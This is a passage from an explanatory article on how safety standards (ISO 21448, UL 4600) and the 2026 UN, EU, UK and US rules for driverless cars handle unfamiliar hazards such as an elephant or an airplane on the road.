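ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, is one of two voluntary standards that guide this work. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to reduce known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

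Once someone thinks of testing a car with an elephant beside the lane, that scenario is no longer unknown. The test shows whether it is hazardous, but not how many other hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of. The failure rate with newly proposed objects gives a rough idea of that number. If outsiders suggest 60 new kinds of object and the car fails with 12 of them, many unknown hazards probably remain. If it fails with none, there is some reason to think that few remain.

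UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose development Koopman led, requires a safety case. It lists many things for the developer to consider but doesn't set road tests with a pass mark. Under the standard, the developer also chooses measurements that would show, after release, if a claim in the safety case is false. For the second claim in the table, the measurement could be how often cars in service brake hard with nothing in their path.

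In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise the terminology of industry safety standards for focusing on specifically identified hazards. Driverless cars operate in an open world, where any list of hazards is bound to be incomplete. A safety case that dealt separately with an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot and a train would have the same weakness.

### What the rules require

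On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulations consist of two documents with largely the same technical content. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while the Global Technical Regulation takes effect only when a country writes it into its own law, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the software company AUTOCRYPT.

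Both require at least the safety level of a competent and careful human driver. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

Neither appears to require a test with unfamiliar objects as such, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that an annex to Regulation No. 185 describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animal welfare, proposed counting animals as road users. Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

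The UN group has also been writing guidance that it hopes will be adopted in March 2027. One proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would name animals among the things a car may meet in test scenarios. Another, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would list animals "in or adjacent to the roadway" as safety-relevant objects because nobody can expect them to follow traffic rules. If the final guidance includes this wording, it will nearly describe the elephant test.

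Including the airplane and the boat depends on a broader principle, which AUTOCRYPT describes as the goal of preventing deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Several airplanes have made emergency landings on American roads since 2023, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that an airplane on a highway is not foreseeable.

Manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in June 2026 would require them to document each simulation tool's scope and limitations. For an elephant test, a manufacturer would need to say, for example, whether the simulated lidar models the animal's skin and whether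 anyone has compared the simulated walk with a real elephant's. Evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary traffic would not establish either point.

A manufacturer may also be unable to explain why a car that uses an end-to-end model passed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group consider specific requirements for such models, saying it is difficult to reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

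The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission requires both performance tests and documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios. The rules also include principles for judging the credibility of virtual tests. The French transport ministry's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (DGITM, 2024) describes the aim as covering the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations. This aim allows for unfamiliar objects but does not prescribe any.

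The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is almost the same as the UN's. The Act lists no test objects and leaves the details to later safety principles and regulations.

The United States has no federal rule that requires a safety case or a test with unfamiliar objects. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN text and on how it might relate to future American action. The agency otherwise spent much of the first half of the year easing regulation of manufacturers, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

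NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving in July 2026. Possible chapters include safety cases and advanced testing methods. The agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027, so researchers can still propose tests with unfamiliar objects.
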